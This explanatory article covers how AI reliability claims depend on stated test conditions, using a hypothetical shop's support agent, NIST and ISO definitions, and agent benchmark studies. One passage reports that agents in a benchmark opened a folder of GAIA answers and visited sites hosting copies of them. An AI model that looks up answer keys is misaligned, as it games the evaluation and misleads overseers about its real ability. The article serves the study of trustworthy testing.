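# Recording the conditions of AI stress tests, and what the record lets a reliability claim say

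## What is a reliability claim, and why does it need stated conditions?

A reliability claim is a statement that a system will do its required job without failure, under given conditions, for a given period or number of uses. Engineers have made such claims about aircraft and nuclear reactors for decades. Companies now make them about AI systems, including AI agents, which work towards a goal with some independence, calling software tools and choosing their own next steps. Much of the evidence comes from tests, some run under ordinary conditions and others, called stress tests, under harder ones such as reworded requests, failing tools or deliberate attack. Both kinds of test show how the system performed under particular conditions, so a reader who does not know those conditions cannot judge where else the result is likely to apply.

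Suppose an online shop announces that its support agent completes 97% of requests. The agent talks to customers, looks up orders and issues refunds. A reader cannot tell from the announcement which requests the testers used. The testers may have taken them from a month of real traffic, or written their own and left out angry customers and requests for refunds that shop policy forbids. The reader also cannot tell which version of the agent they tested, or whether the order database was up the whole time.

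The number of runs also matters, because two tests can produce the same 97% success rate with very different uncertainty. If testers run 100 requests once each and 97 succeed, a standard 95% confidence interval extends from about 91% to 99%, even assuming the requests were a fair sample of real ones. If 9,700 of 10,000 requests succeed, the uncertainty is about a third of a percentage point either way.

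### The standard definition, part by part

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines reliability as an item's ability "to perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". NIST took this definition from ISO/IEC TS 5723, *Trustworthiness. Vocabulary* (2022), a shared vocabulary published by the international standards bodies. It appears in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for organisations that build or use AI, which NIST is now revising. Before anyone can apply the definition to a real system, someone has to decide what each part of it means for that system.

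To make "as required" specific, the shop has to write down what counts as a completed request. The agent might only have to close the conversation, or it might have to refund the right amount, within policy, after checking who the customer is. This requirement determines the failure definition, the rule for deciding which outcomes or actions count as failures.

"Without failure" is a stricter standard than a high average success rate. If each request has an independent 97% chance of success, a run of 20 requests has a 54% chance of finishing without a failure, and a run of 100 has about a 5% chance. So a shop with a 97% average has little basis for promising failure-free service, even for an afternoon.

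The time interval can be measured in units other than clock time. Railway engineers use nearly identical wording, and ERA's *Reliability*, a vocabulary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways, allows running hours, cycles or kilometres instead. For a support agent, the natural unit is the request or the conversation. Calendar time still matters because a result from March concerns a different product if the shop swaps the model or rewrites its refund policy in June.

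NIST reads the "given conditions" as the conditions of expected use, and the railway entry notes that they may include maintenance and modes of operation. In AI testing, it helps to distinguish nominal conditions from the operating envelope. Nominal conditions are the ordinary conditions that serve as a test's baseline, such as clearly worded requests with every tool working. The operating envelope is the full range of users, inputs, tools and circumstances for which the shop says the agent works. It is usually wider than the nominal conditions and may well include customers who write badly and a database that sometimes times out. A test under nominal conditions covers only part of such an envelope. To cover the rest, testers apply stress conditions, which are deliberate, describable departures from the baseline that may make failure more likely.

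The same vocabulary defines robustness as a system's ability "to maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". NIST extends this to unanticipated uses, and adds that a robust system should keep potential harm low in unexpected settings. Robustness therefore concerns how a system performs as conditions change, while reliability concerns its performance under fixed conditions. Two agents might each complete 97% of requests with a working database. If the database starts timing out and one drops to 96% while the other drops to 60%, only the first is robust to that fault. They would still be equally reliable in a deployment where the database never fails.

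AI researchers use the word "reliability" less consistently than this. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, distinguishes reliability from robustness and uses the word only for consistent performance over time and across repetitions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) instead treats robustness as one of four dimensions of reliability, along with consistency, predictability and safety. A reader who sees only the word "reliable" in a company's announcement therefore has to find out whether anyone varied the conditions at all. The ISO/IEC wording allows both uses, provided that the conditions are written down.

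### Why an average is not enough

Announcements like the shop's tend not to distinguish between accuracy, capability and reliability. In agent testing, accuracy usually means the average share of tasks an agent gets right. Capability is what the agent can do at least sometimes, while reliability is what it does every time under the stated conditions.

Two imaginary agents show how far these can come apart. Each gets a set of 100 tasks and succeeds on 70% of them. The steady agent always succeeds on the same 70 tasks and always fails on the same 30. The erratic agent has a 70% chance on every task, every time, as if it rolled dice. A trial is one run of one task under one set of conditions, and with a single trial per task nobody could tell the agents apart. Repeated trials separate them quickly:

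| Expected result over 100 tasks | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Successes in a single run | 70 | 70 |
| Tasks whose outcome changes between two runs | 0 | 42 |
| Tasks that succeed at least once in five runs | 70 | 99.8 |
| Tasks that succeed in all five runs | 70 | 16.8 |

On any one task, the erratic agent has a 0.3⁵ chance, or about 0.2%, of failing five times in a row, and a 0.7⁵ chance, or 16.8%, of succeeding five times in a row. Researchers write the probability that all k runs of the same task succeed as pass^k. The erratic agent is far more capable by the at-least-once measure, since it can be expected to solve almost every task at least once in five runs, but it is far less reliable by pass^5. Neither difference would be visible from the average alone.

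Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that an operator can plan around failures on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks, but not around failures that change from run to run. The shop could send the steady agent's 30 bad tasks to human staff and keep the agent on the other 70. The agent would then have modest capability but be highly reliable on a narrower set of tasks. To do this, the shop must be able to recognise a bad task before the agent starts on it. If the 30 failures share no visible feature, knowing that they are fixed helps much less with requests that nobody has tested.

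A setting is a choice about how to run the system, such as a prompt, a time limit or the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. Settings affect results even though testers don't intend them as stress. Results can also vary by chance, even when testers try to prevent it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, warns that outputs vary even at temperature zero, for instance because of how a provider batches requests. It advises evaluators to run several trials per test item and record how many they ran.

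Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent, but they deny that high accuracy short of that makes consistency stop mattering. *New Paper*, a companion essay by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, puts the level at which unpredictable errors cease to be a concern for autonomous, high-stakes work at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. That range is a judgement, not a measurement, and a shop that hands out small refunds could reasonably accept less. At 97%, though, 3 requests in every 100 go wrong, and it matters whether the failures are always foreign-currency refunds or could fall on any request.

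### The model is only a part of what customers meet

The support agent in the announcement has several layers. The model is the trained network that produces text. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and lets it act as an agent. The deployed system includes both, along with the order database, the refund rules, the agent's permissions, the chat window and the staff who handle whatever the agent passes on.

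The EU AI Act makes a similar distinction, treating models as essential components of AI systems but not as systems on their own. The European Commission reasons that an agent will typically count as a system because it contains a model and usually has an interface.

A buyer cannot rely on a model's public test results alone, partly because failures can arise between the parts of a system. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an out-of-date procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, a technician believes it, and the wrong repair follows, although no single component appears to have broken. A test of the model by itself would not have included the out-of-date document. It would also miss a tool whose data format has changed or a permission that is too broad.

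Naming the model does not fully specify the system being tested. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that different providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, for example because they allow different lengths of input. Scaffolds add more variation. Rabanser and colleagues used one scaffold for each of their two benchmarks and acknowledge that others could have yielded qualitatively different results. Pan and colleagues draw the strict conclusion that a reliability claim needs measured results from the exact configuration in deployment. They want any change to the prompt, policy, model, tools or workflow documented and the affected parts retested, which is expensive for a product that changes every week. A test of the bare model gives a buyer some idea of what the system might be able to do, but it cannot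 replace a test of the system.

### The reliability triangle

Pan and colleagues hold that a reliability claim is valid only if it has a clear definition of failure, a well-specified operating envelope and well-documented evidence. They call these three requirements a reliability triangle. The envelope covers the intended users, the expected inputs, assumptions about the tools, and the drift and hostile conditions the system is expected to face. The evidence combines tests before release with monitoring and incident analysis afterwards, and it remains valid only while the conditions stay materially the same.

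They define failure more broadly than most announcements would. An unacceptable process counts as a failure even if the outcome is right, so an agent that breaches privacy or takes an unauthorised action on the way to a correct refund has failed. But an agent that notices it lacks support for an answer and hands the case to a person has behaved reliably.

Such choices change the score even when the agent's behaviour is the same. Suppose the shop's agent handles 1,000 requests and completes 970, but skips the identity check in 40 of those. It passes 20 of the other 30 to staff for good reason. If the shop counts completions alone, the agent scores 97%. If it treats the skipped checks as failures, the score is 93%. If it also counts the 20 handovers as successes, the score is 95%.

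Pan and colleagues give a real example from self-driving cars in which every part of the claim is specified. The envelope is testing on California's public roads from December 2017 to November 2019. A failure is a disengagement, meaning that the car leaves autonomous mode, rather than a crash. The evidence consists of mandatory reports of events and miles driven. Waymo had far more disengagements than Zoox, 224 to 58, but a much lower rate per thousand miles, 0.083 to 0.593. Miles are the exposure, meaning the amount of use over which failures were counted. The failure definition misses cases where a car behaves dangerously and nobody takes over, but a reader can see this gap because the definition is written down.

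Rabanser and colleagues doubt that the classical definition of reliability transfers directly to AI agents. In their view, the field has not agreed on what counts as an agent's failure. An agent may also meet web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed at design time, so there is no fixed pattern of demand over which to calculate a failure rate. The operating conditions also shift as the surrounding software and the users change. They propose measuring behaviour now and working on a formal definition at the same time. Pan and colleagues think engineers can already apply the established methods, adding new measurements where those methods fit agents poorly. The two positions are closer than they sound, and how well the classical definition applies depends largely on the system. A shop that uses an agent to handle refunds can list its refund types, languages and tools, and count requests.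 The maker of a general assistant that browses the open web cannot do this, and would have to limit any firm reliability claim to a narrower job.

The standard wording does none of this work by itself. CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made the complaint about NIST's definitions directly: they leave open what it means to "perform as required" and which "variety of circumstances" is relevant. The complaint accompanied a study that CSET funded at Stanford, in which researchers evaluated more than 500 image-recognition models on tasks such as spotting cancer in medical images. They scored each model on five measures:

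- accuracy on data like the training data
- accuracy on slightly different data
- the ability to flag data that is very different
- how well the model's confidence matched its results
- resistance to tampered images

Almost all the changes to training improved one measure and left the others roughly the same. The main exception was starting from a model that already had broad training, which improved results overall but slightly reduced accuracy on familiar data. The models were older image classifiers, so the particular correlations may not hold for today's agents. The warning that a good score under one condition is weak evidence about another is more likely to still apply. For that reason, CSET advised against any single technical specification or test procedure for reliability. It recommended deciding for each use which aspects of reliability matter and how to test them.

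## What counts as a stress condition for a deployed model?

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes testing criteria for AI systems in government. One criterion requires agencies to test the reliability of AI output through stress testing over an extended period, simulated edge cases and operation under "extreme conditions". It doesn't define "extreme". One agency could comply by running its chatbot for a weekend with a slow database, and another by sending its chatbot misspelled questions. Both could report a pass after very different tests.

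A more usable rule is that a stress condition has four parts:

- a factor that can vary in real use
- a nominal value for that factor
- a departure from the nominal value
- a way to state how large the departure is, which gives the stress level

### Clear cases, unclear cases and non-cases

Suppose testers make 20% of tool calls fail for the online shop's support agent. The factor is whether a call to the order database or payment service succeeds, which varies in any real deployment. If every tool worked in the baseline test, the nominal value is a failure rate of zero, and the departure is the rise to 20%. Testers also need to state the unit, which here is failures per tool call. If the agent makes five calls per request, each with an independent 20% chance of failing, it will meet at least one failure in 67% of requests, so failing 20% of calls is a much harsher condition than failing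 20% of requests.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, expresses faults as a probability per tool call. Rewording has no natural unit, so Gupta defines a scale for it. Each type of change to a request, such as swapping in a synonym or adding an irrelevant detail, has a weight, and the weights add up to a score between 0 and 1. On both scales, zero is the unaltered baseline. But a request with a rewording score of 0.2 need not be twice as hard as one with a score of 0.1, because Gupta chose the weights. A reader also needs the list of changes to know what the score means.

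A longer conversation is a less clear case, because the normal length depends on the product. If most of the shop's customers finish within six messages, a conversation of 40 messages is a departure from normal use, and the number of messages shows how large a departure. In a companion app, 40 messages might be normal. Longer conversations also tend to include new requests and changes of subject. Pan and colleagues cite a study of long dialogues under adversarial pressure, in which abrupt shifts in meaning sharply raised the risk that a model would give inconsistent answers. Testers who record only the number of messages could blame length for a failure that a change of subject caused.

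Whether a request in another language counts as a stress condition depends on the deployment. Rabanser and colleagues group translations with rephrasings, as changes to an instruction that a robust agent should handle. Treating Polish this way suits a shop that sells mainly to English speakers and occasionally gets a message in Polish. But if a third of the customers write in Polish, it belongs in the baseline, and a test without it has unrepresentative nominal conditions. Languages don't fall on a single scale of difficulty, but testers can still describe the departure from the baseline by naming the language and giving the share of requests written in it.

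A harder question usually fails the four-part test. If the shop's agent normally refunds single orders and a tester asks it to reconcile two years of partial refunds, the tester has changed the job and is mostly measuring capability. "Harder" may also mean only that models get the question wrong more often. The stress level would then depend on the failures it is supposed to help explain. Rabanser and colleagues found no systematic relationship between robustness and task difficulty on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks at three levels of difficulty. This is only weak evidence for treating the two separately, because most models scored close to the maximum on two of the three robustness measures.

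A hard question can count as a stress condition if the tester can say what makes it hard without referring to how often systems fail on it. In *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021) call identical twins a particularly stringent stress test for facial recognition. Twins are in a sense a harder question, but the task is still to tell people apart, and the tester can name the factor that has changed, which is how alike the two faces are. The nominal value is the likeness between strangers, and a similarity score could measure the departure from it.

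### Kinds of stress condition

Most conditions that testers apply to deployed systems fall into six groups. The units below best suit a support agent, and other products may need different ones.

| Kind | Example for the shop's agent | Unit or scale |
|---|---|---|
| Input variation | Customers make the same request in other words or with typing errors | Share of words changed, or a score built from listed changes |
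| Changed environment or data format | The order database renames a field or writes dates differently | Number of fields or formats changed |
| Infrastructure faults | The payment service times out | Failures per 100 tool calls |
| Load and duration | A sale triples traffic, or a customer keeps one conversation open for days | Requests per minute, tokens of context, messages or hours per session |
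| Shift in users or subject matter | The shop opens to business buyers or starts selling medicines | Share of requests from the new group or on the new subject |
| Deliberate attack | Someone tries to obtain refunds that the policy forbids | Attempts allowed, or hours of effort |

Context is the text a model takes in when it produces an answer. Context length and traffic are different stress conditions. A conversation that has run for days may put little strain on the servers but give the model a lot of text to keep track of.

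Researchers draw the boundaries between these groups differently. Rabanser and colleagues treat a renamed parameter as a change in the environment. Gupta lists a changed data format as a fault, alongside timeouts, while Pan and colleagues place format changes and tool faults together under the environment. The difference matters because an agent can often get past a brief timeout by retrying, but retrying won't restore a renamed database field. An agent might handle timeouts well and renamed fields badly, and a record that mentions only "faults" wouldn't show this.

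Software testers also have an older and narrower meaning for "stress test". The software-testing company imbus, in its glossary entry *stress testing*, limits the term to workloads at or beyond the expected limits, or to reduced resources such as memory. Its entry *load testing* covers expected use, from quiet periods to peaks. By these definitions, tripling the shop's traffic could be a stress test, but rewording a customer's request could not. The Digital Transformation Agency has separate criteria for load and for fault injection, so its "extreme conditions" presumably go beyond both, but agencies have to guess how.

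### Stress conditions and settings

A test condition counts as a stress condition, rather than a setting, when the tester chooses it to make the agent's work harder. Temperature is usually a setting. Rabanser and colleagues set it to zero so that any remaining variation between runs would come from other sources, such as how busy the servers were. For reasoning models, which don't let users change the temperature, they kept the providers' defaults. They acknowledge that zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at a higher temperature that gives better accuracy. Although they didn't choose the temperature to make the work harder, another laboratory would still need to know it to repeat the test.

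The same factor can be a setting in one test and a stress condition in another. Testers comparing several agents might stop every run after ten minutes to control costs. This time limit is a setting, and they would prefer it not to affect the outcome. But the shop might promise customers an answer within 60 seconds and run its agent with limits of 60, 30 and 15 seconds to see when it starts skipping identity checks. In that test, the time limit is a stress condition with a nominal value of 60 seconds.

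Settings and stress conditions can also interact. Suppose an agent must wait 20 seconds after each failed tool call before it can try again. Three failures in a row take up a minute, which leaves it time to finish the request under a ten-minute limit but no time under a 60-second limit. If the test record includes the fault rate but not the time limit, a reader may conclude that the agent handles faults badly when the deadline was much of the problem. The record therefore needs both values, along with a note of which ones the testers varied on purpose.

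### Stress tests in machine learning

A choice made during training can also affect stress results, even if it has no visible effect on ordinary ones. This was the central finding of *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020), an important source for how machine-learning researchers now use the term "stress test". The paper defines stress tests as evaluations that probe a model with specially designed inputs to check an explicit statement of how the model should behave. A tester might compare results across subgroups of the data, measure average performance on data that differs from the training data in a specific way, or alter individual inputs and see whether the output changes when it shouldn't. The subgroups can include levels of difficulty, so this definition is looser than the four-part test.

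D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training. On ordinary photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On versions of the same photographs pixelated at the benchmark's highest intensity level, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs gave little indication of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

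A larger and more accurate classifier did much better on pixelated images, averaging 55.5%, but its copies still varied far more on them than on ordinary photographs. The researchers found a similar pattern in ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease. These copies differed more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test images. The test set for the new camera had only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard set, but the difference remained after the researchers allowed for sample size.

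D'Amour and colleagues call the cause underspecification. Many different solutions can fit the training data and score equally well on more data of the same kind, so arbitrary details of training determine which one the developer ends up with. These solutions may behave differently when conditions change. The experiments used image classifiers and language models from 2020 or earlier, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current systems. Still, a stress result applies only to the particular trained model that was tested. If a developer retrains the shop's model by the same method and gets the same ordinary score, the old stress result may no longer hold.

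### Accelerated tests in reliability engineering

Reliability engineers, by contrast, began stressing products because good ones take too long to fail. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) gives the example of a washing-machine bearing with a median life of 12 years at eight loads a week. At 112 loads a week, the median life falls to about ten months, provided that faster use doesn't change how many loads the bearing can survive. Engineers can also raise temperature, humidity or voltage to make a part age or break sooner, then use a statistical model to estimate its life under normal conditions.

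Hong and colleagues adapted these methods to AI. They set aside ageing, since software usually doesn't age, and replaced temperature and voltage with other sources of stress. Their scheme has three kinds of acceleration:

- **Use-rate acceleration** means running the system more often, such as driving an autonomous car 200 miles a day instead of 20.
- **Input-data acceleration** means giving it more difficult inputs, including noisy data, identical twins and deliberate attacks.
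- **Environment acceleration** means testing it in situations beyond those in its training data.

They also count injected errors as a form of stress. Pan and colleagues adopt the scheme with some changes. They move error injection under input data and give weather, data formats and tool faults as examples of environment acceleration. For agents, they add conditions such as corrupted memory and web content designed to trap them. Yili Hong is an author of both papers, so they are not independent.

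Use-rate acceleration is often not a stress condition under the four-part test. If the shop sends its agent 10,000 separate test requests overnight, it may collect a month's worth of exposure, but no single request becomes harder. This changes if the requests compete for the same servers or reach a provider's rate limit, because the test then also applies load. The bearing example depends on a similar assumption, that running the machine more often doesn't change the way it wears out. For an AI system, testers can check whether the faster rate makes a difference by running a sample of the requests at the normal rate and comparing the results.

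### Whether attacks belong under reliability

Rabanser and colleagues limit reliability to natural variation and incidental faults, and leave adversarial attacks out of their evaluation. Pan and colleagues include adversarial conditions in the operating envelope, so their reliability claims have to cover attacks expected in operation. Smith, Martinez and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories take a position in between. In *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, they propose a single assessment that examines performance, supporting infrastructure and attacks separately. The Digital Transformation Agency also treats attacks separately, saying that agencies "must" carry out stress testing and fault injection but only "should" carry out adversarial testing.

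The best reason for leaving attacks out is that they have no stable rate. A database times out about as often whether or not the agent copes well. But an attacker who finds a weakness can exploit it again and tell others, so the agent's failures may lead to more attacks. The success rate also depends on the attacker's skill and persistence, which testers can imitate but can't sample the way they sample ordinary customers.

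The boundary between ordinary and hostile use is hard to maintain in practice, though. Rabanser and colleagues themselves use a simulated customer service benchmark to check whether agents resist attempts to get around company policy. A customer who invents a story to get a refund is part of a shop's normal business, but is also mildly attacking the agent. If anyone on the internet can message a system, a reliability claim that excludes all hostile users leaves out people who will certainly message it.

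Tests without attacks can support a claim about how often the agent fails customers who aren't trying to break it, while tests with attacks can support a claim that it withstands a particular kind of attack for a given number of attempts. Averaging the two failure rates produces a number with little meaning. Suppose the agent fails 3% of ordinary trials and 40% of attack trials. If the testers ran equal numbers of each, the average is 21.5%, which would be the shop's failure rate only if half of its requests were attacks. If they instead assume one attack per 1,000 requests, the average is 3.04%, which barely reflects a serious weakness. The shop is better off including attacks in its envelope, as Pan and colleagues recommend, and reporting the results separately.

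### Inside the operating envelope or beyond it

Testers also disagree about how far to push a system. Pan and colleagues want engineers to stress the stated envelope, concentrating on its most informative regions and on the boundaries where failures become more likely or more severe. According to the 2024 review *System Reliability Engineering in the Age of Industry 4.0*, the traditional reason for staying inside the envelope is that tests within a product's specification limits yield results that transfer to real conditions, whereas deliberate overloading provokes failures quickly but allows only a qualitative assessment.

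Other engineers deliberately test equipment beyond its standard limits. IEC (2024), a technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission, advises makers of aircraft electronics to do this to expose built-in weaknesses and find the equipment's operating margins, meaning how much further it can go before it fails. Escobar and Meeker accept such tests as a way to find flaws, but consider it very risky to predict normal performance from them. They mention a costly effort to remove a failure that appeared only under high stress and would never have occurred in actual use. They accept that engineers can sometimes make such predictions if they know enough about how the failure happens. Engineers rarely know that much about failures in a language model.

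Some of the disagreement comes from the word "envelope". Hong and colleagues use it to mean the range of the training data when they recommend going beyond it. The operating envelope may include situations that were never in that data. If the shop promises service for a product launched last week, requests about it may lie outside the training data but are well inside the operating envelope.

Suppose the shop's envelope allows up to 5% of tool calls to fail, which is what it sees on a bad day. Trials at 0%, 2% and 5% can support a claim about the service customers should expect, and trials at 10%, 20% and 40% can show where the agent breaks down. If it breaks down at 8%, the shop has little margin and should probably fix the agent or the database before the next busy season. If it keeps working until 40%, the shop has more room for an unusually bad day. A test at 20% would therefore measure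 this shop's margin, but it would measure everyday service for a shop whose suppliers fail that often.

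## How are stress conditions applied to AI agents, and what have the tests found?

Fault injection means making tools or services fail on purpose, at a known rate, during a test. To make 20% of an agent's tool calls fail, for example, testers put software between the agent and its tools. The software passes most calls through unchanged and returns an error message or a damaged answer for the rest, and the agent has to carry on. Testers apply other stress conditions in much the same way, by rewriting a request before the agent reads it or by renaming the fields in a tool's reply. They then compare the results with runs in which they changed nothing.

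Two studies show in detail how stress conditions are applied to AI agents. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, so their study is the better guide to how agents perform. Gupta tested only two, both now old, but proposed a useful way to report several stress conditions together. Both studies injected faults at a level of "0.2", but the agents in one faced a very different amount of trouble from those in the other.

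### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. The part of GAIA they used has 165 questions that call for web browsing, reading files or running code, and each has one short correct answer. In τ-bench, the agent provides airline customer service to a simulated customer and passes a task if the booking database ends up in the right state. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because others had found errors in the remaining 24, including wrong answer keys.

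For the baseline, every agent attempted every task five times under unchanged conditions, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. The researchers then applied three kinds of stress, one at a time.

For the rewording condition, GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and unfinished sentences. The main results use this hurried style, though the protocol also has milder versions, such as swapping in synonyms. On τ-bench, the simulated customer can be told to write the same way for the rest of the conversation.

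The format-change tests used the middle of three strengths. A field called "reservation_id" became "reservationId", 14:00 became 2:00 PM, and replies arrived inside an extra layer of data. The test software translated the agent's calls back to the original format before running them, so the database stayed the same.

To simulate faults, the researchers gave each call a 20% chance of going wrong. They specified seven kinds of fault and how common each should be. Timeouts, server errors, rate limits and network failures made up 90% of the faults. In the other 10%, the reply was cut short, unreadable or empty.

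The researchers also had to fix problems in the unchanged baseline. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, lists several leaks that they closed before the final version. Agents could open a folder containing the GAIA answers, and some went directly to websites that host copies of them. A missing software component also made agents fail every task that involved a particular type of spreadsheet. Such errors matter for stress results because the baseline is the denominator of every robustness score.

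### How the scores work

Outcome consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result each time it repeats a task. For each task t, the researchers take p̂ₜ, the share of runs that succeeded, and then average over all T tasks:

C = (1/T) × Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when success and failure are equally likely. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), or (2p − 1)². A task solved 80% of the time therefore scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, as does one solved 20% of the time. With five runs, only three scores are possible: 1 if all the runs agree, 0.36 if one differs, and 0.04 if they split three to two.

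The two imaginary agents each succeed on 70% of tasks. The steady one always fails the same tasks and scores 1. The erratic one has a 70% chance of success on every task and should score 0.16, but over five runs it will average about 0.33, because a short lucky or unlucky streak looks like consistency. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but it averages 0.2 over five runs.

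This formula replaced a faulty one. According to Princeton University, the first version overestimated the variance, so any task with mixed results scored zero. A task solved four times out of five got 0 instead of 0.36. The consistency scores of 30% to 75% in Rabanser and colleagues' companion essay come from the earlier version, so they aren't comparable with the 0.55 to 0.87 now on the dashboard.

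The three robustness scores are simpler. Each divides accuracy under stress by accuracy at baseline, and caps the result at 1:

R = min(accuracy under stress ÷ baseline accuracy, 1)

The ratio is 0.9 whether an agent's success rate falls from 80% to 72% or from 40% to 36%, because either way the agent keeps nine-tenths of its successes. An operator would probably see the two falls differently. Failures rise from 20 to 28 in every 100 tasks in the first case, which means 40% more complaints to deal with, while in the second they rise from 60 to 64, or about 7%.

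A ratio can also give a weak agent an excellent score. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku*, a results page for one of the oldest models, lists 20.5% accuracy on τ-bench and a perfect 1.000 for robustness to both faults and rewording. The model had few successes to lose under stress. Capping the ratio at 1 adds a smaller distortion, because it removes chance improvements under stress but still counts chance declines.

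### What the researchers found

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability rose only a little. Rabanser and colleagues calculate overall reliability as the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. They report safety separately because averaging could obscure rare disasters. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The same model's consistency can also differ considerably between the two benchmarks. Princeton University's *Agent*, the page for GPT-5.5, lists scores of 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA. The researchers suggest that structured tasks make it easier to behave consistently, though they acknowledge that other differences between the benchmarks may contribute.

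The finding of small gains needs careful interpretation because the consistency score gives full marks to an agent that fails every time. In Princeton University's *Benchmark*, the dashboard's page on GAIA, the least accurate agent, at 12.9%, has an outcome consistency of 0.84, the same as three agents with accuracies between 68.5% and 79.2%. If an agent improves from never solving a task to solving it half the time, its consistency on that task drops from 1 to 0. The score is independent of capability by design, so agents can become much more useful while the line on the reliability chart stays flat. Pass^k would record such an improvement, and is also worth checking for a buyer who needs the job done every time.

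The robustness results are uneven. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their baseline accuracy when tools failed, and all 15 kept at least 91% when formats changed. Rewording the questions should make no difference, but agents kept between 66% and 100% of their baseline accuracy when it was done. The most accurate agent kept 88%, a substantial drop from 79.2% on the original questions to about 70% on the reworded ones.

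On τ-bench, most leading models handled the rewording well. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because an airline request leads to only a few sensible sequences of tool calls, which limits the damage from a misreading. On GAIA, a slight misreading can lead the agent to run the wrong web search, and every later step builds on that search. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

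The paraphrases may also account for some of the variation. One original question printed in the paper asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located. One of its rewordings mentions France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify them. A paraphrase that accidentally drops a detail would make the task harder. The score therefore reflects both an agent's sensitivity to wording and any flaws in GPT-4o's paraphrases, so a careful record would include the paraphrases.

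### Why the faults did so little damage

Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents tolerate real technical failures but do worse when a request is rephrased. The way they inject faults suggests a less surprising explanation, that agents rarely see the faults. According to their published pseudocode, the test software first retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. The agent sees a fault only if all three retries fail, which happens in 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of cases. Since 20% of calls have a fault, the agent sees one in only about 2.1% of calls.

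An agent that makes five calls per task would then meet a fault in about 10% of tasks. If every injected fault reached it, the figure would be 67%. Even an agent that gave up whenever it saw an error would keep about 90% of its baseline accuracy on five-call tasks, so a score near 1 is little evidence of how well an agent handles errors. Longer tasks are a harsher test, since the same agent would keep about 65% at 20 calls per task. Retrying is also likely to work, because each new call gets a new random draw.

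Many real systems retry failed calls automatically, so the design isn't unrealistic, but the fault score partly measures the retry software. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Babu and Agrawal, 2026) shows how much such software can do by itself. Its main experiment used 100 tasks, no live model, and the same schedule of faults for each recovery method. Software that simply retried completed 94.5% of the tasks, or 85.3% when allowed only one recovery attempt.

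### The researchers' own limits, and two objections

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their changes cover only some of the conditions agents meet in practice. They didn't move data to a new database structure, switch to a new version of a tool's interface or change the layout of documents. They also used only one scaffold per benchmark and relied on a language model to judge safety violations, which it sometimes gets wrong.

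In an appendix they answer two objections. One is that sufficiently capable agents will be reliable anyway. They reply that agents will stay well short of perfect accuracy because researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. This reply works better for research than for a particular business, since an online shop's refund requests don't get harder as models improve. If an agent eventually handles nearly all of them correctly, the shop will have much less use for a separate consistency score, although it would still want to know how the agent behaves when the payment service goes down.

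The other objection is that reliability, as Rabanser and colleagues define it, isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time is consistent but not very useful. They answer that users can change the weights or leave out measures that don't suit them. That seems right, but it weakens the case for a single overall score, because two buyers with different needs could reasonably rank the same 15 agents differently.

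### ReliabilityBench and the reliability surface

Gupta's ReliabilityBench reports reliability separately for each combination of conditions, as a surface R(k, ε, λ), where k is the number of times the agent must succeed in a row, ε is the level of rewording and λ is the level of injected faults. Each value of R is pass^k averaged over all tasks at the given ε and λ. R(1, 0, 0) is the ordinary success rate, and R(2, 0.2, 0.2) is the chance of succeeding twice in a row with reworded requests and failing tools. A shop that needs at least 90% reliability could use the surface to find the combinations of conditions under which its agent falls short.

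Testers have to measure pass^k by repeating tasks instead of calculating it from the average success rate, because most agents will fall between the steady agent and the erratic one.

Gupta wrote 20 tasks, five each in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Two types of agent attempted them. ReAct alternates between reasoning and using tools, and Reflexion adds a step in which the model reviews its failures. Each agent ran each task twice at every combination of three rewording levels and two fault levels, which makes 480 runs per model. With two models and another 320 runs to compare different kinds of fault, the total is 1,280 runs.

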